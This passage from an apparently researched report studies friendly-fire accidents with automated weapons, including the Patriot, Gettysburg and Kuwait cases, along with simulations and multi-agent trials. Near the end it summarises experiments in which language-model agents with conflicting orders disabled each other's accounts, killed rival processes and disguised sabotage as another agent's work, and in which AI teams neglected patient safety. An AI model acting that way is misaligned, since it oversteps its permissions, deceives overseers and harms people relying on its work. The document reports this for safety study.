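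Much of this comes from people checking each other. Separate teams in different compartments set the four engines, and as many as a dozen people listen in and react to anything unusual. Even the most junior sailor on deck has a duty to stop flight operations if they see a danger, and won't be punished for a false alarm. Many officers and senior sailors know several jobs besides their own and can take over in an emergency. Everyone except the newest arrivals teaches somebody, and the researchers compare the ship to "one gigantic school".

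*Machine Failing* (Jeffrey Ding, 2024) reports that American nuclear submarines also have an excellent safety record, which researchers attribute to experienced crews and a commitment to safety. But a highly reliable crew can become unreliable within hours, as happened on the submarine Greeneville in 2001. The Greeneville surfaced under a Japanese fisheries training ship and sank it, killing nine people. APSF (2003), a newsletter on patient safety in anaesthesia, reports that the sonar operator and another technician did not question the captain's actions, although their jobs required them to.

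AIhub's *Robust human organizations* (2019) applies this research to AI, prompted by Scharre's work on autonomous weapons. The people who prepare a weapon could adopt most of the carrier practices. One team could enter the target list and search area, and another could check them independently. Any technician could have the right to block a launch, as could a neighbouring unit with a patrol in the area. Far fewer of the practices apply after launch, because no sailor can wave off a fully autonomous drone. Drones could check each other's targets, but if they all ran the same software, the checks would be no more independent than if one team set all four engines.

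Carrier crews also get a great deal of practice. They may make 600 to 1,000 engine settings in a day of heavy flying, so they have many chances to find and correct mistakes. When the Navy cut two weeks from one ship's preparation to save money, Rochlin and colleagues saw the risks rise. Autonomous weapons from separate commands might meet only in occasional exercises before a war, and opposing ones would hardly meet. Rochlin and colleagues also accept that commanders in wartime take risks with safety they would avoid in peacetime, and Ding notes that many of the military operations in this research were non-combat, so safety did not have to compete with other goals.

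An army could still do much more joint practice with its own weapons than it would by default. But new software would make some of that experience obsolete, much as an aircraft carrier's crew has to relearn a great deal after the ship leaves the shipyard before it can run flights at full pace.

High reliability in one team also doesn't guarantee it in another. *Organizing for Reliability* notes that the original studies covered parts of organisations, such as flight operations, which may not represent the whole. The Enterprise, for example, had recently run aground on a rock off San Diego despite its landing record. When several weapons share an area, the organisation that has to be reliable includes every command that sends one there. According to APSF, a naval battle group behaves reliably only if all its members act together and share information openly.

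### Decisions made years before combat

The crew of one new carrier could not arrange the aircraft efficiently, partly because the model they used for planning had been installed at right angles to the real deck. Ding argues that many military accidents begin with design faults like this.

He blames the waterfall model. A military writes down what it wants, a contractor designs and builds it, and the people who will use it try it only near the end, when changing the basic design is slow and expensive. This leads to accidents because controls and displays confuse their users, designers never find out how people will really use the system, and known hazards are left in place as too expensive to fix. In 1991, for example, a Patriot battery failed to stop an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia. Its clock lost precision when the computer ran for a long time. Specialists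 knew this and had written a fix, but they had not treated it as urgent because they didn't expect crews to run the system for so long without restarting it.

Ding's method is process tracing, which means following the chain of causes in a case and checking which theory predicts each link. He looks especially for faults that people already knew about, that didn't make the system more complex, and that better training could not have solved, because only his theory predicts those. He also looks for signs that poor development created the complexity or the untrained crews that the other theories blame. His evidence includes declassified documents and interviews with people who built and tested the systems. All four of his cases are American:

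| Case | What happened | What Ding traces it to |
|---|---|---|
| Cruiser Vincennes, 1988 | The crew shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people | A display that did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending |
| Patriot batteries, 2003 | Friendly-fire incidents in Iraq | Known identification faults that nobody had fixed |
| Destroyer John S. McCain, 2017 | The ship hit an oil tanker, and ten sailors died | Touch-screen steering, designed with too little attention to its users |
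| Kabul airlift, 2021 | Planning software coped with 2,627 flights | Developers who worked closely with users and fixed a failure within 12 hours |

Ding illustrates his argument with the Vincennes case. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking fighter might. To tell whether it was climbing or descending, they had to compare altitudes taken at different times, in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, told Ding that he had argued furiously in the 1970s for a display that would show the change directly. The Navy's input on the written requirements was a single meeting of a few hours. The 153-page official investigation mentions the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA.

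Arkin uses the Vincennes to illustrate scenario fulfilment, but Ding reports that later studies put more of the blame on too much information and awkward displays, which weakens Arkin's example.

Ding thinks the two older theories, normal accident theory and high reliability theory, are incomplete because they cover what happens once a military has a system but leave out the contractors who built it. Normal accident theory predicts unexpected faults, but many of these faults were familiar. Under high reliability theory, safety depends on letting experienced people depart from procedure when necessary. But the captain of the McCain had got used to running the steering system in a backup mode that removed safeguards, partly because he did not understand some of the system's automatic functions.

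If Ding is right, accident rates depend on choices made long before a war. RCA won the Aegis contract 19 years before the airliner was shot down, and the Navy announced the contract for the McCain's system nine years before the collision. A fully autonomous weapon would leave its users even less chance to work around a bad design. Its developers would also need to hear from people other than its operators. American pilots knew that Patriot radars kept locking on to them, but they were not the Patriot's users. When weapons share an area, the people who know most about a hazard may work for another command.

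Ding and Lewis disagree about what makes procurement safe. An American programme took 91 months on average to go from analysing requirements to having a usable system, and Lewis thinks this long process is a safeguard because it screens out problems. Ding thinks a slow sequence of separate stages can lock problems in. The disagreement has become more urgent because the US Secretary of War has called for the military to adopt AI at "wartime speed", according to ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), which urges Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions. A military that fielded software quickly without listening to its users would lose the safeguard Lewis describes without gaining the user feedback Ding recommends.

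Case studies chosen because something went wrong can't show how often things go wrong. Ding says military software typically follows the waterfall model. If 95% of it did, three accidents picked at random would all involve waterfall software 86% of the time (0.95³), even if the model had no effect on safety. Hindsight can also distort how we judge the decisions that preceded an accident. RCA's managers had reasons to reject Jaffe's display, including limited screen space and the risk of overloading the crew, and those reasons might look sensible if the Vincennes had held its fire.

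Ding partly answers the problem of hindsight, because government auditors had finished their interviews about Aegis testing before the airliner was shot down. They found that crews in the tests could work out roughly when and from where a threat would come. This shows that the tests were poor, but not that better ones would have saved the airliner. The Kabul airlift is his only example of a success, and he acknowledges that it was a single mission. It also involved scheduling software, not a weapon, and the likely result of a mistake was an aircraft taking off without refuelling support.

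To get actual rates, CNA proposes that states compare how often autonomous and other weapons cause inadvertent engagements. For weapons that share an area, states would also have to count the encounters that ended harmlessly, because a low number of accidents might otherwise mean only that there had been few encounters.

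## What combat accidents with automated weapons show

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly jets, killing three airmen. The Patriot can fire without its crew's approval, so these shootdowns are among the closest things to an accident with a fully autonomous weapon that anyone has investigated in detail. There is also a rough estimate of how often the Patriot encountered friendly aircraft during the invasion without firing on them.

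### The Patriot's automatic mode

A Patriot crew can operate its battery in two modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to approve each launch, so the battery is a semi-autonomous weapon. In automatic mode, the battery fires at whatever its software classifies as a threat unless an operator stops it, so it is a supervised autonomous weapon.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard would have met few friendly aircraft at that height, and its users would have tolerated many mistakes in a nuclear war. The Patriot covers lower airspace, where friendly aircraft fly.

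Hawley, an Army psychologist who has worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years, reports that the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to it because Iraq's Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to approve every step. After the war, the Army was very pleased with the results, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning that the Army was heading for trouble.

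### How the Patriots shot down two friendly jets

In late March 2003, a Patriot battery's software classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery's rules allowed it to fire at such a missile in self-defence.

IFF equipment should have exposed the mistake, but a Defense Science Board task force found that it "performed very poorly". The task force noted that many training exercises had already shown this, and it was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem.

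The operator was the remaining safeguard. By Scharre's account, the battery was in semi-automatic mode and could not fire without approval, but the operator accepted the classification and approved the launch. Both members of the Tornado's crew died. An Army investigation later criticised the Patriot units' culture of "trusting the system without question". An operator who believes a missile is heading for the battery's own radar also has a strong reason not to spend time checking.

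Commanders then wanted a second check before any launch. They ordered the batteries to put their launchers on standby, so a battery would fire only if someone brought a launcher back to ready, but they left the software in automatic mode.

On 2 April, a Patriot system showed an incoming ballistic missile that didn't exist. Investigators attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference, which the Army's non-standard arrangement of radars in the field may have caused. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. Hawley writes that the officer meant only to prepare for an attack, and either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot what that implied.

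The interceptor was designed to destroy its target by hitting it, and it switches on its own seeker as it gets close. Hawley believes the seeker looked for the ballistic missile, found nothing, and locked on to a nearby US Navy F/A-18 Hornet. The Hornet's pilot died. Scharre gives this explanation only as a possibility, and Hawley was his source for it, so the two accounts are not independent. According to Scharre, Army investigators still could not say why the interceptor hit the jet.

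If the interference explanation is right, radars that were each working properly combined to produce a false missile track that none of them would have shown alone. The rest of the accident depended on people. The standby rule gave them a chance to prevent the launch, since without it the battery would presumably have fired with no order. But the rule worked only if the officer remembered, while apparently under attack, that "ready" meant "fire".

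An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. He calls the shootdowns normal accidents in Perrow's sense, a description that fits the false track better than the Tornado. The Army had known for years that IFF performed poorly, and Hawley had warned about excessive trust in the automatic mode 11 years earlier. He says a technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him the 1992 paper "predicted everything that happened to Patriot".

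### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot

Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot fired an anti-radiation missile at an American Patriot battery. According to news reports at the time, the battery's radar had locked on to the jet. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody.

This accident comes closer than the others to two weapons provoking each other. A radar lock can be the last step before a launch, so firing was a reasonable response to what the pilot could detect. A simple machine could have responded the same way, and a Harpy would attack the radar without being locked on to.

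The exchange could also have continued, though there is no evidence that the battery tried to fire. The pilot's missile was the kind of threat the crew who shot down the Tornado thought they were facing. A battery in automatic mode might have fired an interceptor at it, which would have been correct, since the missile was about to hit the radar. But if the interceptor had missed and its seeker had then found the F-16, as Hawley thinks happened with the Hornet, a radar lock would have led to the loss of a friendly jet without any false track or broken equipment.

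### One in five, or one in a million

The Patriots engaged 11 targets during the invasion, and two of these were friendly jets. Army investigators called this rate of 18% "unacceptable". But Scharre notes that the Army had deployed 60 batteries and that coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights. The Patriots therefore shot down one friendly jet for every 20,500 flights.

The rate looks even lower per encounter. If each of the 41,000 flights had passed each of the 60 batteries once, there would have been 2.46 million encounters, and the Patriots would have attacked a friendly aircraft in fewer than one in a million of them. The real number of encounters is unknown, because many flights never came near a battery and others may have passed several. The Defense Science Board said only that it was in the millions.

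The two measures apply to different situations. Before takeoff, a pilot faces about a one in 20,500 chance of a Patriot attack during the flight. When a battery is about to fire, the chance that its target is friendly is about one in five.

The answers differ so much because friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered real threats. Suppose a weapon always shoots down enemy missiles, but also attacks a friendly aircraft once in every million encounters. With nine enemy missiles and two million friendly encounters, it will attack all nine missiles and about two friendly aircraft, so about 18% of its targets will be friendly. If the enemy fires 90 missiles instead, the share falls to about 2% (2 out of 92), even though the software is no better and the weapon shoots down just as many friendly pilots. The 18% figure reflects how few missiles Iraq fired as well as how good the Patriot was.

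It also comes from only 11 engagements. If they were independent, the standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 52%. They probably weren't, since the batteries shared software, training and habits.

Both figures help explain why supervision failed. Almost one in five launches (18%) should not have happened, which suggests that checking every launch was worthwhile. But errors were so rare per encounter that an operator could watch friendly aircraft pass for weeks without seeing one. Major General Michael Vane, who asked Hawley's laboratory to study the shootdowns, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

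After a Patriot shot down the Hornet, the Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, forbade them to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. No Patriot fired again during the invasion. Hawley points out that waiting for approval is often too slow to stop ballistic missiles, and that the coalition was lucky that no more were fired. People limited the harm by more or less taking the Patriot out of use.

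Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". This describes the moment before the Tornado launch well, but it overstates how automated the whole campaign was. People changed the rules after each shootdown, which they could do because every battery still had a crew who could receive new orders.

### Mistaken identity in the Red Sea and Jordan

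The crew of the German frigate Hessen checked with allies before firing at the American MQ-9 drone in February 2024. Presumably the allies they asked didn't know about the drone. The Hessen had joined a European mission to protect shipping, while the United States was leading a separate mission to protect the same shipping. Afterwards, Sprenger reports, an American official said the two sides were investigating "to ensure safe deconfliction of airspace".

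The drone was undamaged and continued its mission only because both missiles missed, not because of the crew's judgement. More reliable missiles would have destroyed it. The German defence minister announced that the frigate had also shot down two hostile drones, so holding fire whenever a target was uncertain would also have been risky.

The enemy drone that hit the Tower 22 base in Jordan a month earlier killed three American soldiers and wounded dozens of others. Two unnamed officials told Baldor and Madhani that it flew in low and that nobody tried to shoot it down, and suggested that the defenders had mistaken it for a returning American drone. If they were right, the harm came from an interaction between a friendly drone and the defences, although neither attacked the other.

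Later press reports disputed that explanation, describing an early military assessment that the defenders never detected the drone, perhaps because it flew so low. If that assessment is right, the American drone's return was a coincidence and the problem was the base's sensors. The low approach fits both explanations, so Tower 22 is weak evidence that friendly drones confuse air defences.

### The Gettysburg

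The US Navy has published a much fuller account of how the cruiser Gettysburg shot down a friendly jet. The Gettysburg ran air defence for a group of ships, led by the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, that was fighting the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, F/A-18 Super Hornet jets were returning to the carrier after a night of strikes and Houthi counter-attacks. The cruiser's crew mistook two of them for Houthi anti-ship missiles and fired at both within about a minute.

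The two people in one jet watched a missile turn towards them and ejected just before it hit. The other crew lit their afterburners, and another missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the cruiser had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

Several systems that should have identified the jets had failed or were working badly. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and that the radar plane overhead was having radar problems. Link 16, the network ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been unreliable for weeks and had gone down for about three hours that evening. The ship's IFF equipment was also faulty, but the sailors on duty didn't know. They thought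 all the friendly aircraft had landed, and labelled the two jets "unknown".

The people involved also had little practice working together. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the 45 days before the accident with the rest of the group. Its crew had taken no part in planning that day's strikes, and its captain was surprised to learn that commanders had reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships.

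Someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." According to Air Force Times, the battle watch captain then did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. If the cruiser had been firing automatically at one jet a minute, it could have launched about five more missiles in that time. The crew stopped after two, although the published accounts don't make clear why they spared the third jet.

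The Navy mostly blames people for the accident. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites a lack of joint training, weak "backup" among the cruiser's crew and poor cohesion across the group. Investigators found that the captain's decision to fire was neither "reasonable" nor "prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*. The Navy removed him from command in January 2025.

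The summary leaves out the equipment, but the Navy's later spending suggests it mattered. TWZ reports that the Navy has spent more than $55 million since the accident correcting faults in Aegis, the automated combat system on its cruisers and destroyers. An officer told reporters that the IFF problem was "across the board" and not limited to cruisers. This was a potential common-mode failure, since crews on other ships could have been missing the same information. A more careful captain might still have held fire that night, but fully autonomous ships with the same fault would have had nobody to question whether every jet had landed.

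### Friendly fire in the war with Iran

The accident that destroyed the most aircraft happened on 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war with Iran. Three F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from the American command for the region, blamed Kuwaiti air defences. All six crew members ejected and survived.

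The "air defences" seem to have been a piloted fighter rather than a missile battery. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the matter who believe that at least one Kuwaiti jet was responsible. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) relays a report that a single jet fired three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace, though TWZ could not confirm it. If the report is true, a human pilot made the kind of repeated error that people fear from machines, firing three times before anyone stopped it.

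Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* ("Three American F-15Es destroyed by friendly fire"), writes that the information released by September, more than six months after the incident, did not account for all the factors behind the misidentification.

An opinion article, Defense Daily's *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense*, argues that the Kuwaitis followed their procedures correctly, but the procedures wrongly assumed that all the allies saw the same picture of the sky. This would make the shootdowns a pure interaction accident, with no broken part and no careless operator. The explanation is plausible and resembles what happened to the Hessen, but no published official finding supports it. An argument about shared radar tracks also doesn't fully explain why a pilot in the air misidentified three large jets.

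Iran offers a different cause. Binnie (2026), in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*, describes a state television interview in which three men with obscured faces said they had attacked an American camp in Kuwait with two F-5 fighters, and that their intrusion caused the confusion. CENTCOM's mention of Iranian aircraft gives the story some support. But Iran has an obvious reason to claim credit, and the men appear to date their mission to the second day of the war, not the third.

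In the most recent case, an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026, after Iran had launched drones and missiles at shipping and American forces. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026) quotes CENTCOM's preliminary assessment that the pilot, who survived, ejected because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". It is unclear whether anything hit the F-16, and in its statement CENTCOM did not identify the other aircraft or say whether it had a crew.

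Much less is known about drones. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists 81 American aircraft reportedly lost or damaged in the war by early October, and attributes only the three F-15Es to friendly fire. But at least 45 of the 81 are MQ-9 drones, and it gives no individual causes for their loss. Iran probably shot down many of them, and there is no evidence that allies shot down any. Still, three is a minimum for friendly fire, because the cause is least clear for the drones, which are the aircraft most like those that autonomous weapons would meet.

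Friendly fire on drones happens even outside combat. In Texas, the American military shot down a border agency's drone with a laser. The incident became public quickly, but it happened at home, where the drone belonged to another government agency and no enemy could have been responsible.

### Fully autonomous weapons on both sides

No confirmed combat accident has involved fully autonomous weapons on both sides of the encounter. In almost all of these cases, a person is known or believed to have approved the shot, and most of the targets had people on board. The Hornet shootdown came closest, because the battery fired automatically once its launchers were ready. But an officer had ordered the launchers readied, the crew could have aborted the missile, and the target was a piloted jet.

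The lack of known accidents between fully autonomous weapons is only weak evidence that such accidents are unlikely. Armies have rarely used these weapons, and even more rarely near each other. An accident between two of them would also be hard to discover. Most of the known accidents with automated weapons came to light because someone ejected, radioed for help or died. If two drones without communications links destroyed each other over a battlefield, their owners would probably know only that neither had come back, and would blame the enemy.

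The cases show that interaction matters, mostly because one force or system did not know where another was or could not confirm that it was friendly. Weapons rarely reacted to each other. The clearest case in which one did is the F-16 that attacked the Patriot radar. Equipment had also failed in some of the best-documented accidents, so they are poor examples of accidents between systems that all worked as designed. In the table, "crewed" describes an aircraft whose pilot chose the target.

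| Case | Systems involved | Level of autonomy | Interaction failure | Human role | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, March 2003 | Patriot and British jet | Semi-autonomous, by Scharre's account | IFF did not correct a false classification | Operator trusted the software and approved | Two killed |
| F-16 and Patriot, March 2003 | American jet and Patriot radar | Crewed jet; battery did not fire | Friendly radar lock looked like a threat | Pilot fired | Radar damaged |
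| Hornet, April 2003 | Patriot and US Navy jet | Supervised autonomous | Probable radar interference created a false missile | Officer readied launchers without meaning to fire | One killed |
| Tower 22, January 2024 | Base defences, enemy drone and returning American drone | Unclear | Possible confusion between the drones; disputed | Nobody tried to shoot | Three killed, dozens wounded |
| Hessen, February 2024 | German frigate and American MQ-9 | Semi-autonomous | Transponder reportedly off; separate missions | Crew asked allies, then fired | None; both missiles missed |
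| Gettysburg, December 2024 | Cruiser and two US Navy jets | Semi-autonomous | IFF and data-link faults | Captain decided to fire; late order to stop | One jet lost; crew survived |
| Texas, 2026 (not combat) | Military laser and border agency's drone | Unclear | Two agencies failed to identify each other's systems | Unclear | One drone lost |
| Kuwait, March 2026 | Kuwaiti fighter, reportedly, and three American jets | Crewed, if reports are right | Misidentification; cause not established | Pilot reportedly fired three missiles | Three jets lost; crews survived |
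| Strait of Hormuz, December 2026 | Unidentified American aircraft and F-16 | Unclear | "Incorrect targeting" | Under investigation | One jet lost; pilot survived |

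## What trials and simulations of several autonomous systems show

There has not yet been a confirmed accident between two fully autonomous weapons in combat, but trials and simulations can run several autonomous systems together. In July 2025, during a US Navy test off California meant to showcase the Pentagon's best drone boats, one boat drove over another.

### Two drone boats off California

Reuters, which obtained videos of the collision, reported on 20 August 2025 that one boat stalled unexpectedly. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second boat hit the stalled boat's starboard side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. The boats came from two rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (The Maritime Executive, 2025) identifies the stalled boat by sight as a Saronic Corsair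 and the other as a BlackSea GARC, which came in at high speed and rode up on a wave just before the impact.

Another BlackSea boat had been in an accident on 23 June, during a separate test. A support boat was towing the BlackSea boat when the BlackSea boat suddenly accelerated and capsized it, throwing the support boat's captain into the water. Rescuers picked up the captain, who declined medical attention. The Maritime Executive attributes the accident to someone sending "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on".

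A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that software faults and human mistakes both contributed to the two accidents, and that the boats' onboard systems failed to communicate properly with separate autonomy software. L3Harris, a third company, supplied autonomy software for some of the Navy's boats. After the collision, the Pentagon office that acquired technology for the tests indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth close to $20 million. Reuters does not report that either boat in the collision was running L3Harris's software, and the Pentagon did not answer questions about the cause, though the timing of the pause suggests that officials blamed the software. L3Harris said it stood behind the product's safety.

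If the anonymous source is right, the breakdown was inside the boats, between one company's equipment and another's program, not between the two boats. This is still a good reason to worry about mixing makers' systems, because wherever two companies' products connect, each company may have misunderstood the other. But a boat should avoid a drifting object whoever built it, so two boats of the same make might have collided in the same way. Neither report says who or what was steering the GARC, which can run autonomously or by remote control. If a person was steering, the collision is hardly evidence about autonomy.

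The accident shows how a failure in one machine can create a hazard for the next, which could also happen with armed drones on a crowded route. Neither boat was attacking anything, so the accident isn't evidence about target selection, and nothing suggests that the boats had conflicting objectives. Two accidents in about a month also aren't enough to calculate an accident rate without a count of how often such boats passed each other safely. The Navy could probably collect that count, as BlackSea had delivered more than 100 GARCs by then.

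### Searching simulations for accidents

A simulation can test thousands of combinations of events, while a trial at sea can test only a few. Alexander, Kazakov and Kelly (2006) used simulation to analyse hazards in a military "system of systems", a group of separate, varied and partly autonomous systems that work together, in *System of systems hazard analysis using simulation and machine learning*. Alexander and Kelly explain the method more fully in a paper with Ruth Alexander-Bown in the *Proceedings of the 2008 Workshop on Complex Systems Modelling and Simulation* (Stepney, Polack and Welch, 2008).

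Ordinary safety analysis deals poorly with errors whose effects depend on other units. If a reconnaissance aircraft mistakes a civilian car for an enemy tank, what happens to the car depends on which other units are nearby, what procedures they follow, when the report arrives and whether the people reading it are expecting an attack. Under some circumstances, an accident may happen without any failure, even when every unit behaves normally.

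The engineers first turn a description of the force into a simulation in which each aircraft, vehicle or headquarters is an agent with its own behaviour. They choose the accidents that worry them, such as a collision between aircraft, and the missions the force will carry out. Then they list deviations, the ways an agent might depart from its expected behaviour, such as losing its radio. They find these systematically by applying five guide words to each of six parts of a generic agent.

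Next the engineers run the simulation with different combinations of deviations. There are usually too many to try them all, so they estimate how likely each deviation is and skip any combination whose joint probability falls below a threshold. For example, 40 possible deviations can be combined in 2^40 ways, or about 1.1 trillion. Suppose each deviation has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening on a mission, and the threshold is one in ten million. Any two deviations have a joint probability of one in a million, which is above the threshold, but any three have a joint probability of one in a billion, which is below it. The engineers therefore need only 821 runs: one with no deviations, 40 with one and 780 with two.

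Skipping unlikely combinations of deviations is safe only if the deviations are independent. If a jammer can cut three drones' links at once, the chance of losing all three may be one in 1,000 instead of one in a billion, and a search that multiplied the separate probabilities would skip the case. Engineers would have to think of the jammer beforehand and enter it as a separate deviation. This method can therefore easily miss common-mode failures, although they may be the most damaging kind.

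A machine-learning program then looks for rules that connect deviations with accidents, for example that when aircraft 1 loses radio contact, it collides with aircraft 2. Another tool traces an accident back through its chain of causes to the start of the run or an outside event. Suppose an air-defence battery holds its fire for 20 minutes so that a friendly drone can pass. The learning program might find that the battery shoots down the drone whenever the drone leaves late. The tracing tool would show that the battery had resumed firing on unidentified aircraft as ordered, so the engineers would know to change the orders rather than the radar.

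Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly report that the method produced "some interesting hazards" in two case studies, one hypothetical and one from industry. They want to see it repeated in a real development project, and they don't offer it as proof that a system is safe. They think it is worth using if it finds one real hazard that other methods missed, even if it also produces some false ones. A result with no hazards is much harder to interpret, because the simulation might have missed a hazard in the model, or the model might have left out a real one. They worry that a detailed simulation with attractive animation could persuade engineers that finding no hazards means there are none.

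The work by Alexander and colleagues is the closest in this area to the subject of fully autonomous weapons. One of their examples is a drone that receives an enemy's position, sets a goal of destroying the enemy and drops a laser-guided bomb. The method would work best for weapons of one force, whose engineers can read all the software, and worst for opposing weapons, whose behaviour they would have to guess. It must also be run again whenever an update changes how a weapon behaves. Alexander has since worked on related tools, including a 2016 method that uses simulation and automated search to test how several drones avoid conflicts with each other.

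### Agents trained apart and agents that are identical

In simulations like these, engineers write the agents' rules. More recently, researchers have put language models in shared environments and let them decide what to do. As with the language-model wargames, the failure rates don't apply to a drone's targeting software, but some of the reasons for failure might.

An early experiment by Hammond and colleagues, now mainly of historical interest, tested what happens when agents learn incompatible conventions. Models trained on different driving conventions failed to coordinate in 31 of 40 runs (78%), against 2 of 40 (5%) for base models without that training, a gap too large to be chance. The training that prepared each model for its own roads seems to have caused the failures. This is a concern for armies, because two allies that each train drones on their own procedures could get the same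 result. Since the problem was miscoordination, either ally could fix it by adopting the other's convention, provided someone discovered the mismatch before launch.

Giving every agent the same training creates a different problem, because the agents can all make the same choice. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a test in which nine identical agents each chose one of two services for a job, without seeing the others' choices. Service A could complete six jobs and service B two, but the agents didn't know this. Some groups saw a record of a recent success at A. In groups where all nine agents then chose A, each agent had used the evidence sensibly, but B was left idle and the group completed six jobs instead of a possible eight.

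Some randomness would have helped. If each agent had chosen A with a probability of 81%, the group would have completed 7.29 jobs on average. The same arithmetic applies to nine drones that can see two groups of vehicles but can't communicate, whatever software they run. Identical drones with identical information will tend to attack the same group, which wastes ammunition and crowds the airspace above it. Having each drone choose at random would spread them out, and assigning targets before launch would work even better.

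Identical agents can also ruin a resource by competing for it. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, describes agents that managed jobs for a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded the system with programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. This is close to Manheim's model of a contest for a shared resource. Drones on one radio channel could avoid this problem if their designers fixed how often each may transmit.

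### Three agents with incompatible orders

Anthropic also ran what is probably the closest software test of conflicting objectives. It told three copies of the same model to rewrite a program running on a shared computer, each in a different programming language. Only one version could end up running, and none of the copies knew at first that the others existed. Researchers watched for four hours, with 120 episodes for each model.

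The agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. Although none had been ordered to attack anyone, they disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly found and killed rival processes, and disguised harmful code as another agent's work.

How the fights ended depended heavily on the model. Most runs with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either ended with one agent locking the others out or were never settled. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. The agents that made peace worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile, and many cleaned up their harmful code and asked for a human to step in. This suggests that incompatible orders need not lead to a destructive fight and that better reasoning can help.

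Two features of the experiment made peace easier than it would be between weapons. The agents could leave each other messages, which drones under radio silence can't do. They could also undo much of the damage. In some of the Mythos runs, one agent locked out the others, then restored their access and agreed to a truce. A drone that destroys another because of a misunderstanding can't reverse the damage.

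A drone with narrow targeting software, however, could not devise most of these attacks, because it cannot reason about why another machine is in its way or write new code to sabotage it. The experiment is more relevant to AI that plans missions or directs groups of weapons. Such a system could be flexible enough to misjudge the purpose of an ally's actions and also be able to act on that mistake.

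### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Agents can also fail together when they share a goal. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked single agents and teams to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each team had one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model.

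The instructions deliberately set two conflicting goals. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Within that budget the software could treat at most 14 patients, so even perfect diagnosis would catch only half the cases, and every agent or team had to decide how much safety to give up.

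Teams of agents usually gave up more sepsis detection than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' software than for the single agents' software. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and five points or less for the other two models.

Across the models, single agents scored about 24 points better than teams. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this difference to diffusion of responsibility. Programmers who each owned one module were less likely to test the finished software on real data, to discover that it was missing sick patients, and to fix the problem if they found it. Once the analysis accounted for whether anyone had tested the software, found harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to about four points and was no longer statistically significant.

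A language model judged these behaviours from the transcripts with access to each run's outcome, so hindsight may have affected its judgements. Experiments that changed the teams provide better evidence. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's code, and having the manager write a safety specification brought the teams back to about the level of single agents. Group chats and mutual review did not do so reliably.

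The result was weaker in a second task, in which the agents built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points, and diffusion of responsibility explained less of the difference. A team's performance on one task was therefore a poor guide to its performance on another, which is a problem for approving a group of weapons after testing it in one kind of mission.

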